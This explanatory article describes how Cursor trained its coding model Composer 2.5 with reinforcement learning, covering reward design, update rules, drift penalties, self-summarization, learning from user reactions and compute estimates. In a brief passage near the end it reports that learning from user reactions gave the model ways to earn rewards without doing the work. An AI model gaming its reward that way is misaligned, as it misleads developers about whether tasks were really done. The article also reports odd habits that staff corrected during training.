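# How Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with scaled reinforcement learning

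## How a coding model is trained by trial and reward

Composer 2.5 is a large language model for writing and editing software. It was released on 18 May 2026, according to handyai's *Model Drop* (2026), and runs inside Cursor, a program in which developers write code with the help of AI models. Anysphere, the company that makes the program, is usually called Cursor too. It launched its first coding assistant in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026), and sold access to other firms' models long before it had its own line, Composer. Composer 2 came out in March 2026.

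Anysphere trained Composer 2.5 while its product was still called Cursor. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), and the product became Grok Build at the end of November. Grok Build kept the software that connects the model to a developer's files, as Bonifacic (2026) noted in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

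Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement over Composer 2 to scaled-up training, more complex environments for reinforcement learning (RL), and new learning methods. In RL, the model attempts a task, receives a score for the attempt, and is updated to make better attempts more likely.

The first of those causes, "scaling training", covers more than RL. The same announcement describes in some detail how Cursor ran continued pretraining, which involves no rewards. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, attributes 85% of the model's compute to "additional training and RL" without splitting the figure between them. In a conference talk, *Recursive Model Improvement*, Cursor engineer Lee Robinson (2026) gave a slightly different account. He said Cursor scaled up training *by* generating more RL environments, trying new learning methods and setting harder problems, which makes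 the three causes look more like one. Neither the announcement nor the talk separates what RL contributed from what continued pretraining contributed.

### The model before any rewards

Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, starting from the same saved copy it had used for Composer 2.

Moonshot had already done the pretraining, in which a model is trained to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text. A token is a short chunk of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Each prediction is followed by a small adjustment to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

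Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on predicting text, using a narrower selection of text. For Composer 2, Cursor used a mix that was mostly code and found that better prediction at this stage led to a better coding agent after RL. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists the additional pretraining data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

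Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion, about 3%, are active for any one token.

### One bug fix, from request to score

Suppose a developer types into Cursor, "The monthly report leaves out the last day of the month. Please fix it." The model only takes in text and produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, does everything else, including opening files. The harness combines the request with standing instructions and a description of the available tools, sends all of this to the model, and acts on the model's output.

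Given that text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The system draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for turning the text so far into probabilities for the next token.

The first few tokens might spell out a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to do something, in this case to search the codebase for "monthly report". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text. A second call opens the file, where a loop runs while `day < last_day`, so it stops a day early. A third changes `<` to `<=`. A fourth runs the project's tests, and one fails because an earlier patch elsewhere adds the missing day back in, so the report now counts that day twice. A fifth removes the old patch, and a sixth runs the tests again.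 They all pass, and the model writes a sentence telling the developer what it changed.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including every message, tool call and tool result. According to *Building Cursor Composer* (Robinson, 2025), the first Composer had about ten tools, mainly for reading and editing files, searching the code, looking up automatic warnings about it and running terminal commands.

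No developer takes part during training. Cursor sets up an RL environment, a runnable copy of a codebase with tools and a way of scoring, and has the model attempt a task in it. The harness matches the one in the product as closely as possible, so that behavior learned in training still works on a customer's machine. When the attempt ends, the model receives a reward, a single number for the whole rollout. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* states that Cursor's reward for that model also covered how succinct the code was and how well it followed good engineering practice.

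### Comparing attempts at the same task

A reward of 1 means little on its own, since the task may have been so easy that any attempt would have passed. The usual remedy is to have the model attempt the same task several times from the same starting point. The attempts diverge because the system draws tokens at random: one searches the code first, another opens the wrong file and has to back out. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's own reward. The difference is that rollout's advantage, and it decides which way the update goes:

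$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This is the policy gradient for one rollout. θ stands for the model's parameters and Δθ for the change to them. At step *t* the model wrote token *a*<sub>t</sub> after seeing all the earlier text *s*<sub>t</sub>, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability it gave to that token. The part beginning with ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to make the token more likely. The update moves in that direction if the advantage *A* is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the formula and shows why it has no term for the behaviour of the environment. For a coding model, this means that search results and test output count as text the model has seen, and only tokens the model wrote have their own terms in the update.

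Four rollouts of the month-end bug might earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Suppose the two that passed ran the tests after the first edit and found the old patch, while the two that failed stopped right after the edit, and the policy gave those two choices equal odds. The successes raise the probability of running the tests, and the failures lower the probability of stopping, which has the same effect because there are only two choices. In a toy policy with one parameter for this choice, averaging the four updates and taking a step of size 1 raises the chance of running the tests from 50% to about 56%. Real steps are far smaller, and they adjust an enormous number of parameters for every token of every rollout at once.

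Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, works through nearly the same four scores and points out that comparing attempts at the same problem cancels out its difficulty. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would give the lone success an advantage of +0.75 and each failure only −0.25, which would strongly reinforce a success the model rarely achieves.

If all four rollouts earn the same reward, each reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the group "produces no training signal", according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. This happened in Verma's first serious attempt at RL, where the task was so far beyond the model that the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. RL of this kind reinforces what a model already manages some of the time, so it needs a capable model to start from. The model also stops learning once it passes every time, and a developer who wants to continue training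 then has to find harder tasks.

Thousands of updates can also move a model far from where it began, and the reward will not measure everything it loses. Trainers often add a penalty for drift, which they measure with KL divergence, the distance of one probability distribution from another. For each possible next token, KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's, then averages those logarithms using the first model's probabilities as weights. The result is zero when the models agree. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.37 measured from the first model and 0.51 measured from the second, so the direction has to be specified. Lambert observes that many recent training set-ups for reasoning models omit the penalty, but Cursor kept one for Composer 2.

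### One score for hundreds of decisions

The month-end bug took six tool calls, but many real bugs take more. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* reproduces a complaint from Cursor engineers' own sessions that a scoring job reported failure after three attempts even though the second and third had succeeded. The code looked fine, but esbuild, a tool that translates code into a form older systems can run, had mistranslated one line, so the error from the first attempt carried over into the later ones. An agent has to work that out from a terse message, a code snippet and production logs full of unrelated warnings.

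Each attempt at a task receives a single score, however long it is. In one published set-up for fixing software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026). Cursor writes that rollouts for Composer 2.5 can span hundreds of thousands of tokens and involve hundreds of tool calls.

The group comparison does little to solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps of a rollout earned or lost that score, because it applies the same *A* to every token in the rollout. In Zhang's example, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 makes an attempt fail, and the dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty. Likewise, if a rollout calls a tool that does not exist but then recovers and passes, the update reinforces the useless call as strongly as the edit that fixed the bug.

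These mistakes average out over enough rollouts. A step with no bearing on the result should turn up in passing and failing rollouts alike, so the pushes toward and away from it cancel. This is why such a crude rule works at all, particularly on short tasks. But a step that matters only slightly takes many rollouts to detect. Suppose one bad tool call lowers the chance of passing from 50% to 49%. It would take roughly 20,000 rollouts with the bad call and another 20,000 without it for that gap to be two standard errors from zero. In a rollout with hundreds of calls, most individual mistakes probably have an effect about that small.

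Some faults, such as a confusing explanation to the developer, may not affect a test-based reward at all, because every test still passes. Extra rewards for style and communication help, but if they also come as one number at the end, they don't identify which message was confusing. Cursor says a final reward is poorly suited to correcting local behaviour such as bad tool calls, confusing explanations and style violations, because it is "a noisy signal for where it went wrong."

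An older approach gives each token its own estimate. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict from any point in a rollout how much reward is still to come, so a step gets the blame if the prediction drops after it. The critic is usually about as large as the model it assists, as Verma notes, and its errors carry over into the updates. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is a lot of extra network to train and keep accurate. Researchers have tried many other methods, and Zhang catalogued 56 from between January 2024 and July 2026. None has solved the problem. *From Outcomes to Steps*, a paper from October 2026, still describes turning one final outcome into reliable credit for single actions as a central challenge. For Composer 2.5, Cursor kept the final reward and added a separate correction aimed at one message at a time.

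## October 2025 to March 2026: the training method Composer 2.5 inherited

The final reward that Cursor kept for Composer 2.5 came from a training method it had developed over three earlier models: Composer 1 in October 2025, Composer 1.5 in February 2026 and Composer 2 in March. Cursor published the details only for Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 followed the same recipe, and Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 confirms the main parts: the Kimi K2.5 starting point, continued pretraining and a reward for the whole rollout. The announcement doesn't cover the exact update rule, the penalty for long rollouts or the summaries that let the model work past its length limit. Cursor probably kept most of these, since it released the two models only two months apart, but it hasn't confirmed this.

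### Composer 1 and 1.5: reinforcement learning alone

Composer 1 launched on 29 October 2025 with version 2.0 of the Cursor program, according to Robinson. Users had liked the speed of an earlier prototype, Cheetah, but did not find it smart enough for daily work. Cursor never disclosed which pretrained model it used for Composer 1. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026) recounts that when someone asked Sasha Rush, Cursor's head of research, whether Composer 1 was a fine-tuned open model, Rush replied that the team was focusing on RL after pretraining. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, later confirmed in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor had focused only on RL for Composer 1.

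The model practised with tools from the product, including semantic search, which finds code from a description of what it does. Robinson reported that semantic search raised Composer's score on questions about a codebase by a relative 23.5%, and that Composer benefited from it especially. He attributed this to Composer having learned during training when to use the tool and what to do with the results.

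Cursor rewarded Composer 1 for using tools efficiently and running them in parallel where possible. It also trained the model to avoid unnecessary responses and claims without evidence. The model developed other habits without a specific incentive, such as writing and running unit tests. Robinson said early versions made too many edits, but with more training the model increasingly searched and read files before changing them.

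For Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled up the same reinforcement learning. Cursor's index of research posts dates the model to 9 February 2026 and credits its better reasoning to "scaling RL over 20x." Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's post, adds that the pretrained model was the same as before. Neither source specifies what increased 20-fold, which could be compute, rollouts or something else. Compute seems most likely, because Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor used more compute after pretraining than during it.

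Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* also lists two new abilities. The model reasoned longer on harder problems, and it summarized its own work when its context window was nearly full. These additions make it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the extra RL.

Composer 2 changed even more at once. It used a new base model and involved what Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* calls the company's first continued pretraining run. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives scores for all three models and for Kimi K2.5 on three tests. CursorBench is Cursor's private test set, drawn from its engineers' coding sessions. SWE-bench Multilingual uses real issues from open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench uses tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal.

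| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's harness | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

On CursorBench, the 20-fold increase in RL came with a gain of about 6 points, and the move to Composer 2 came with a gain of 17. Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its base model, Kimi K2.5, though some of that lead may come from familiarity with the harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi scored 65.1 in Cursor's harness, but Moonshot reports 73.0, almost the same as Composer 2's score. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 has a clear lead over Kimi whether one uses Cursor's figure for Kimi or Moonshot's 50.8.

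### Choosing Kimi K2.5

Cursor compared three open models but ignored their scores on coding-agent benchmarks. It reasoned that RL changes a model's ability to act as an agent so much that the starting level predicts little about its level after training. Cursor instead measured three things it expected to matter more.

To test knowledge of code libraries, Cursor looked for moments when earlier Composer models had needed to read a library's source code or search the web, and turned them into questions with checked answers. In the state-tracking test, a model had to reproduce a file after a long series of edits, and Cursor counted how many characters it got wrong on average. Cursor also measured how well each model predicted Cursor's private codebase, which the models could not have seen in pretraining. It measured this by loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model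 gave to each actual next token, summed over the codebase. A lower loss means better prediction.

| Candidate | Library knowledge (higher is better) | State-tracking error (lower is better) | Loss on Cursor's codebase (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

DeepSeek V3.2 scored best on two of the three tests, but Cursor picked Kimi K2.5, citing its generally strong performance and other considerations such as how efficiently it ran on Cursor's infrastructure. The state-tracking result may deserve little weight, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an error of 103 on that test, worse than all three candidates, and still beat the finished Composer 2 on CursorBench by 63.9 to 61.3.

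### Three stages of continued pretraining

Cursor used most of the compute for this phase on sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter second stage extended the length to 256,000 tokens so the model could handle the long histories that agents build up. The last stage was a short round of supervised fine-tuning on selected coding tasks, in which the model learned to imitate example solutions. Over the run, the loss on Cursor's codebase fell log-linearly, meaning each doubling of training lowered it by roughly the same amount.

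According to Cassano, the model learns about libraries and common code patterns in this phase, plus some general knowledge from web pages. It learns to write both correct and wrong code, because predicting the next token does not teach it to tell them apart. RL then teaches it to write correct code and use its tools properly.

The evidence that better prediction leads to a better agent comes from a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Cursor gave copies of it a small, medium or large amount of continued pretraining, with the amounts spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each copy then went through the same brief fine-tuning and RL run. The copies with lower loss before RL earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps.

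This is decent evidence that continued pretraining was worth the money, but the experiment tested only three levels of compute, on a model with about a thirtieth of Kimi's parameters. Every run also stopped at a fixed step, so we can't tell whether the copies with more pretraining would have finished higher or only improved faster. The result doesn't carry over to comparisons between different base models either. If it did, Cursor should have chosen DeepSeek, which had the lowest loss on its codebase.

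### The update rule

Cursor's RL algorithm for Composer 2 is a simplified form of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method built on the group comparison. Leaving aside its safeguards against large updates and its penalty for drift, GRPO changes the parameters like this:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|o_i|} \sum_t \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

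Here *G* is the number of rollouts in the group, |*o*<sub>i</sub>| is the length of rollout *i* in tokens, *R*<sub>i</sub> is its reward, *R̄* is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor removed the division by length and the division by σ, which leaves

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_t (R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

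**Length.** Dividing by length makes the strength of a correction depend on how much the model wrote. If two failed rollouts both have an advantage of −0.5, but one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 10,000, each token in the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore favors writing more when the model is about to fail. Among successes, it favors shorter rollouts, because each of their tokens gets a bigger boost. Cursor removed the division, as an earlier variant called Dr. GRPO had done. It also considered ignoring rollouts that ran past the maximum length, as some other developers do, but saw no benefit in small-scale tests and kept them.

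**Standard deviation.** Dividing by the standard deviation, σ, puts every group on the same scale, including groups where the attempts don't differ in any important way. The four rollouts of the month-end bug earned 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their advantages are ±0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing gives ±1. If all four attempts fixed the bug but two lost 0.01 for style, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99. The advantages would be ±0.005 and the standard deviation 0.005, so dividing would again give ±1. The update would then give a minor style difference the same weight as the difference between success and failure. Cursor gave this as its reason for dropping the term, and the problem gets worse as a developer adds more small rewards.

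**Group size.** Cursor used a fixed number of rollouts per prompt but has not published the number or a reason for fixing it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran the model during Composer 2's RL, gave 16 and 128 as examples when explaining to Sequoia Capital why several attempts give a more precise signal. If a model passes a task half the time, the standard error of the average pass-or-fail reward is 0.125 with 16 attempts and 0.044 with 128. With a fixed size, tasks of similar difficulty get similarly precise averages.

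**One use per prompt.** Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice. It gave no reason for this either, but the usual worry is that a model will memorize the answers to repeated tasks. Fresh prompts also make the training reward more informative, because every score comes from a task the model has not trained on. The drawback is that a longer run needs more tasks. Later in training, Cursor drew harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by signs such as the number of turns and the amount of reasoning in the rollouts.

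**Measuring drift.** Cursor's penalty for drift uses a different estimate of KL divergence from the one in many open-source programs. An exact calculation would cover every token the model could have written at every step. Trainers usually estimate the divergence from the tokens it did write. Call the current model's probability for such a token *q*, the reference model's probability *p*, and their ratio *r* = *p*/*q*. The two main estimators are

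$$k_1 = -\log r \qquad\qquad k_3 = (r-1) - \log r$$

Both estimators are right on average, because the extra term in *k*<sub>3</sub>, *r* − 1, averages to zero. When the models nearly agree, *k*<sub>3</sub> varies much less. At *r* = 1.1, *k*<sub>1</sub> is −0.095 and *k*<sub>3</sub> is 0.005, close to the small true divergence. But if the current model writes a token that it gave a probability of 0.1% and the reference model gave 50%, *r* is 500, *k*<sub>1</sub> is about −6 and *k*<sub>3</sub> is about 493. A few tokens like that can dominate the estimate for a whole batch.

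The technical report illustrates the problem with two bell curves of equal width. If their centres are *d* standard deviations apart, *k*<sub>1</sub> has a variance of *d*² and *k*<sub>3</sub> has a variance of *e*<sup>*d*²</sup> − 1 − *d*². At *d* = 0.5, *k*<sub>3</sub> has the lower variance, at 0.03 compared with 0.25 for *k*<sub>1</sub>. At *d* = 3, the variance of *k*<sub>3</sub> is about 8,100, compared with 9 for *k*<sub>1</sub>. Cursor chose *k*<sub>1</sub>, accepting more noise when the models are close to get much less when they are far apart.

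### Summaries that share the reward

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Cassano said that Composer 2's context window is 200,000 tokens, but that Cursor extended rollouts to millions of tokens during RL. Self-summarization, which Cursor had introduced with Composer 1.5, made this possible.

Cassano and Rush describe the procedure in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. The model works until its context reaches a set length. The harness then inserts a request to summarize, and the model can think before writing its summary. It continues from a much shorter context that contains the summary, the current plan, the remaining tasks and a count of earlier summaries. On a hard task this can happen several times, so one rollout becomes a series of separate stretches of work.

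The chain still gets a single final reward, and Cursor applies it to every token the model wrote, including the summaries. Suppose the model has to summarize its work on the month-end bug just after the test fails. If the summary mentions the older patch, the model can carry on to a fix, but if it leaves the patch out, the model may go back to the first edit, which was correct, and the attempt may fail. Over many rollouts, summaries that keep the important facts appear more often in successful chains, so the update makes them more likely without Cursor having to specify what a good summary contains. The credit problem still applies, because the single reward doesn't distinguish the summaries that helped from those that didn't.

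Cassano and Rush compared self-summarization with a carefully tuned prompt of several thousand tokens that specified what a summary should preserve. Summaries from the tuned prompt averaged over 5,000 tokens. Composer's were about 1,000 tokens, and its prompt was little more than "Please summarize the conversation." On hard software tasks, with summaries triggered at either 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, self-summarization halved the error that compressing the context introduced.

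Another example comes from Terminal-Bench, where the task was to make the video game *Doom* run on a simulated MIPS processor. An early research version of Composer solved it in 170 turns, at one point condensing more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. In that summary, the model recorded what it had built, which errors it had fixed, and that no picture had appeared yet, and it suggested where to look next.

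### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

RL of this kind can only reinforce what a model sometimes does already, so it may not teach the model anything new. Several papers that Cursor cites argue that it mostly makes a model more reliably produce solutions it could already find, while reducing their variety. One way to check is to compare the model's average score with its best-of-K score, which counts only the best of K attempts at each task.

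Suppose a test has two tasks, and before RL a model solves the first 50% of the time and the second 5% of the time, for an average of 27.5%. With 16 attempts at each, it almost certainly solves the first and has a 56% chance of solving the second, so its best-of-16 score is about 78%. If RL makes the model more dependable but narrows its range, so that it always solves the first task and never solves the second, its average rises to 50% while its best-of-16 score falls to 50%.

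Cursor instead found that Composer 2's average and best-of-K scores rose together throughout RL, both on a held-out set of tasks and on tasks from CursorBench. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush interprets this as a sign that the model was learning new solution paths as well as concentrating on known ones.

The result is evidence against a trade-off between reliability and range. It is weaker evidence that the model learned new solutions, because best-of-K can also rise when a very rare solution becomes less rare. If RL raises the chance of solving a task from 0.1% to 10%, the best-of-16 score on that task rises from 1.6% to 81%, even though the model could already solve it once in a thousand tries. That gain would still matter to a developer fixing a bug, who has little use for a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts. To tell the two explanations apart, Cursor would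 have to give the model many more attempts before RL and see which tasks it still never solved.

Cassano combines the two views: continued pretraining widens the range of things the model might write, and RL sharpens it. Cassano suggested that early in RL, the model mainly learns that it should act like an expert and get things right, which improves it quickly. Further progress takes far more compute, and in that phase the model starts to reason. Cassano presented this as a personal theory without evidence.

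A result from Cognition, a rival of Cursor, suggests that the second phase can go on for a long time. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) started from Kimi K2.7, which had already been through extensive RL, and trained it further. Its score on FrontierCode, Cognition's own coding benchmark, rose from 30.1% to 42.3%. They argue that this challenges the idea of a ceiling on what training after pretraining can achieve. However, the scores are pass rates, so they show that RL kept improving performance, but not whether it produced new solutions or made existing ones more reliable.

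### Paying for effort

A reward for correct code alone gives a model no reason to hurry. For Composer 2, Cursor added a penalty that grows with effort, but ever more slowly:

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

The effort *x* is a weighted sum of the tokens in the model's thinking, tool calls and final message, the tokens its tools return, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. Cursor has not published the weights. The settings *k* and *q* control how sharply the penalty curve bends. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, an effort of 3 gives a penalty of 2, and an effort of 99 gives a penalty of 18, so 33 times the effort brings only 9 times the penalty. The penalty grows at a rate of (1 + *kx*)<sup>−*q*</sup> per unit of effort, which with these settings is 1 at zero effort, 0.5 at 3 and 0.1 at 99.

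The penalty formula does not include task difficulty. It works because Cursor compares attempts at the same task, so only the difference in penalty between them matters. On an easy task, one attempt might take an effort of 3 and another 8, and the higher-effort attempt gets a penalty 2 points larger. On a hard task, attempts with efforts of 99 and 104 also differ by 5, but their penalties differ by only about 0.5. The model therefore learns to finish quickly on tasks where quick attempts succeed, and loses little by taking an extra step on a long task. A constant penalty per step would discourage extra steps equally in both cases.

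Cursor found that the penalty taught the model efficient habits such as making several tool calls in parallel. Reading ten files in parallel still takes ten calls, but one turn instead of ten. For Composer 2.5, Cursor reports better "effort calibration" but doesn't describe how it achieved this.

### Rewards for manners

Cursor also added smaller rewards for coding style and communication, because developers care about both. It penalized some poor uses of tools specific to its product, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. To make the model more precise and easier to steer, some training environments checked the details of tool calls more strictly than the product does, or removed certain tools.

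Cursor's staff watched for odd behaviour during the run and occasionally added another reward to correct it. At one point, the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. It also tended to stop using its other tools and do everything through the terminal.

Cursor has not disclosed how it computed these rewards or how much each counted. Cassano declined to discuss the reward signal with Sequoia Capital. Dzhulgakov said that RL developers in general use automatic checks, such as whether code compiles, and other language models that grade an answer against written criteria. He did not say which of these Cursor used for style or communication.

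### Learning from users

Simulated environments can reproduce a developer's computer fairly well but have more trouble imitating the developer, so Cursor also trained Composer on the reactions of real users, a method it calls real-time RL. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs tests, including CursorBench, to catch any serious decline before it releases the new version.

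The short cycle keeps the training data on-policy, meaning that the model being updated is the same, or nearly the same, as the one that produced the data. Jackson and colleagues write that even with on-policy data, the signal from users is noisy and learning from it takes large batches. Using older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving an updated version to some users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model, and comparing the results. The updated model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give margins of error or say how many sessions they compared. The improvements in quality are small, but they could accumulate because the method can produce a new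 model several times a day.

Real-time RL cannot replace RL in simulation. Each user request gets only one attempt, so there is no group of rollouts to compare, and a bad attempt wastes a real person's time. The model also has to be good before people will use it enough to provide feedback. Dzhulgakov called the method a "cherry on top" of the main training. Feedback will become rarer as tasks get longer, because users who leave an agent working for hours react only at the end, though by then they can judge the whole result. The method also gave the model new ways to earn rewards without doing the work.

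Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 does not mention real-time RL. The model's product page links to the article by Jackson and colleagues, but the same list includes the technical report on Composer 2, so the link does not show that Cursor used the method on Composer 2.5.

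## How much more training Composer 2.5 received, and how it was run

Cursor says its own training accounted for about three quarters of the total compute used to make Composer 2, and 85% for Composer 2.5. It has never published the total for either model, but both started from Kimi K2.5, so the two shares give a rough idea of how much the training grew.

The three-quarters figure dates from March 2026, when Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi, and users found out. On 20 March, Lee Robinson replied on X that about a quarter of the compute came from the base and "the rest is from our training", as Dataconomy reported. He gave this as the reason Composer 2 scored so differently from Kimi. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, conceded that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026),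 and explained that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership.

Cursor named the base model when it released Composer 2.5 and put the 85% figure on its product page. Nobody outside the company has checked that figure or Robinson's. Cursor had reason to want its share to look large in both cases, because Robinson was answering a charge that Cursor had passed off someone else's model as its own, and a product page is advertising.

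### From shares to amounts

If the base model took 1 unit of compute and that was 25% of Composer 2's total, the total was 4 units and Cursor's part was 3. If the same unit was 15% of Composer 2.5's total, the total was 1/0.15, or about 6.7 units, and Cursor's part was about 5.7. Cursor therefore used about 1.9 times as much compute on Composer 2.5 as on Composer 2.

The result is sensitive to rounding because a small change in the base's share greatly changes the total. It also holds only if Cursor counted the base the same way both times.

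| Assumption | Cursor's compute on Composer 2 | Cursor's compute on Composer 2.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of exactly 75% and 85% | 3.0 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Shares of 77.5% and 84.5% | 3.4 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Shares of 72.5% and 85.5% | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| March figure counts only half of the base | 1.5 | 5.7 | 3.8 |

The last row depends on what counts as the base. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to train an earlier model, Kimi K2, and the chart on Cursor's product page has a separate bar for each. Zhijian Jun, in *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, puts each bar at 7.5%. That article is a repost on an aggregator site, but the even split is believable because Moonshot has published token counts of 15.5 trillion for K2 and about 15 trillion more for K2.5. The 85% figure therefore treats both stages as the base. In March Robinson wrote only "the base". If he meant just the second stage,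 Cursor put half as much training into Composer 2 as the simple calculation suggests, and the increase for Composer 2.5 was nearly fourfold. There is no particular reason to think he did, but Cursor hasn't ruled it out.

Cursor also hasn't defined compute. It could mean arithmetic operations or hours of GPU time, and RL usually gets fewer operations out of each GPU-hour than pretraining does. It is unclear whether Composer 2.5 reused any of Composer 2's continued pretraining. If it did, the 5.7 units could include compute spent on Composer 2.

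How much RL grew depends on the split between continued pretraining and RL, which Cursor has not published. If half of the 3 units for Composer 2 went to RL, and Cursor repeated the pretraining at the same size for Composer 2.5, RL would have grown from 1.5 units to about 4.2, or 2.8 times. If Cursor put most of the new compute into pretraining instead, RL might hardly have grown. Sanger wrote in March that Composer 2 had gone through continued pretraining and high-compute RL, "a 4x scale-up". This could mean four times the RL of the previous model. It could also be another way of stating Robinson's figure that the base supplied a quarter of the compute, since the total would then be four times the base's compute.

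On the simple reading, Cursor's training nearly doubled, while the RL for Composer 1.5 had grown 20-fold.

### An estimate of the total

The unit itself can be estimated from the size of Kimi. Passing one token through a model takes about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training on that token costs about three times as much, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. That gives a standard rule of thumb:

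$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Lockwood, in *Kimi K2.5*, lists 32.6 billion active parameters. With 30.5 trillion tokens over the two stages, the base took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Dividing by 0.15 gives 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for Composer 2.5 as a whole, of which Cursor's part would be 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

An outside estimate from release day was higher. elie (2026), a commentator on X, wrote that Composer 2.5's compute budget would be enough to pretrain a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 56 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that is 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 1.7 times the earlier estimate. The rule leaves out Moonshot's own RL and the extra computation for attention, which compares each token with earlier ones and so takes more computation as the text gets longer. Counting both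 would raise the estimate for the base model and every estimate built on it. The two estimates are close enough to suggest the right order of magnitude, but both probably rely on the same 85% figure, so neither confirms the other.

Reports about Cursor's hardware are consistent with this amount of training. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Cursor access to the GPUs of its xAI unit, and SiliconANGLE (2026) cited a Business Insider report that Cursor would train Composer 2.5 on tens of thousands of them. Elon Musk later wrote that the model was "partially trained on Colossus 2", xAI's largest data center, according to Zhijian Jun. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at its 16-bit peak. At 40% of that speed, 30,000 of them would take about 33 days to perform Cursor's 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That fits into the two months between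 the releases, although Cursor's actual chips and their efficiency may have been quite different. The estimate excludes the larger model that Cursor was training from scratch with SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, its first model trained with Cursor, in July (Moon, 2026).

### Updating the model while it is still working

Using that much compute for RL is harder than using it for pretraining, which needs one large cluster of GPUs to train the model on text. RL also needs GPUs for inference, to generate the rollouts, and ordinary computers to run the environments. For Composer 2, Cursor divided the work into four services: training, environments, inference and evaluation. They run in different places and fail independently. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that services other than training had partial or full outages many times during the run without stopping the training job.

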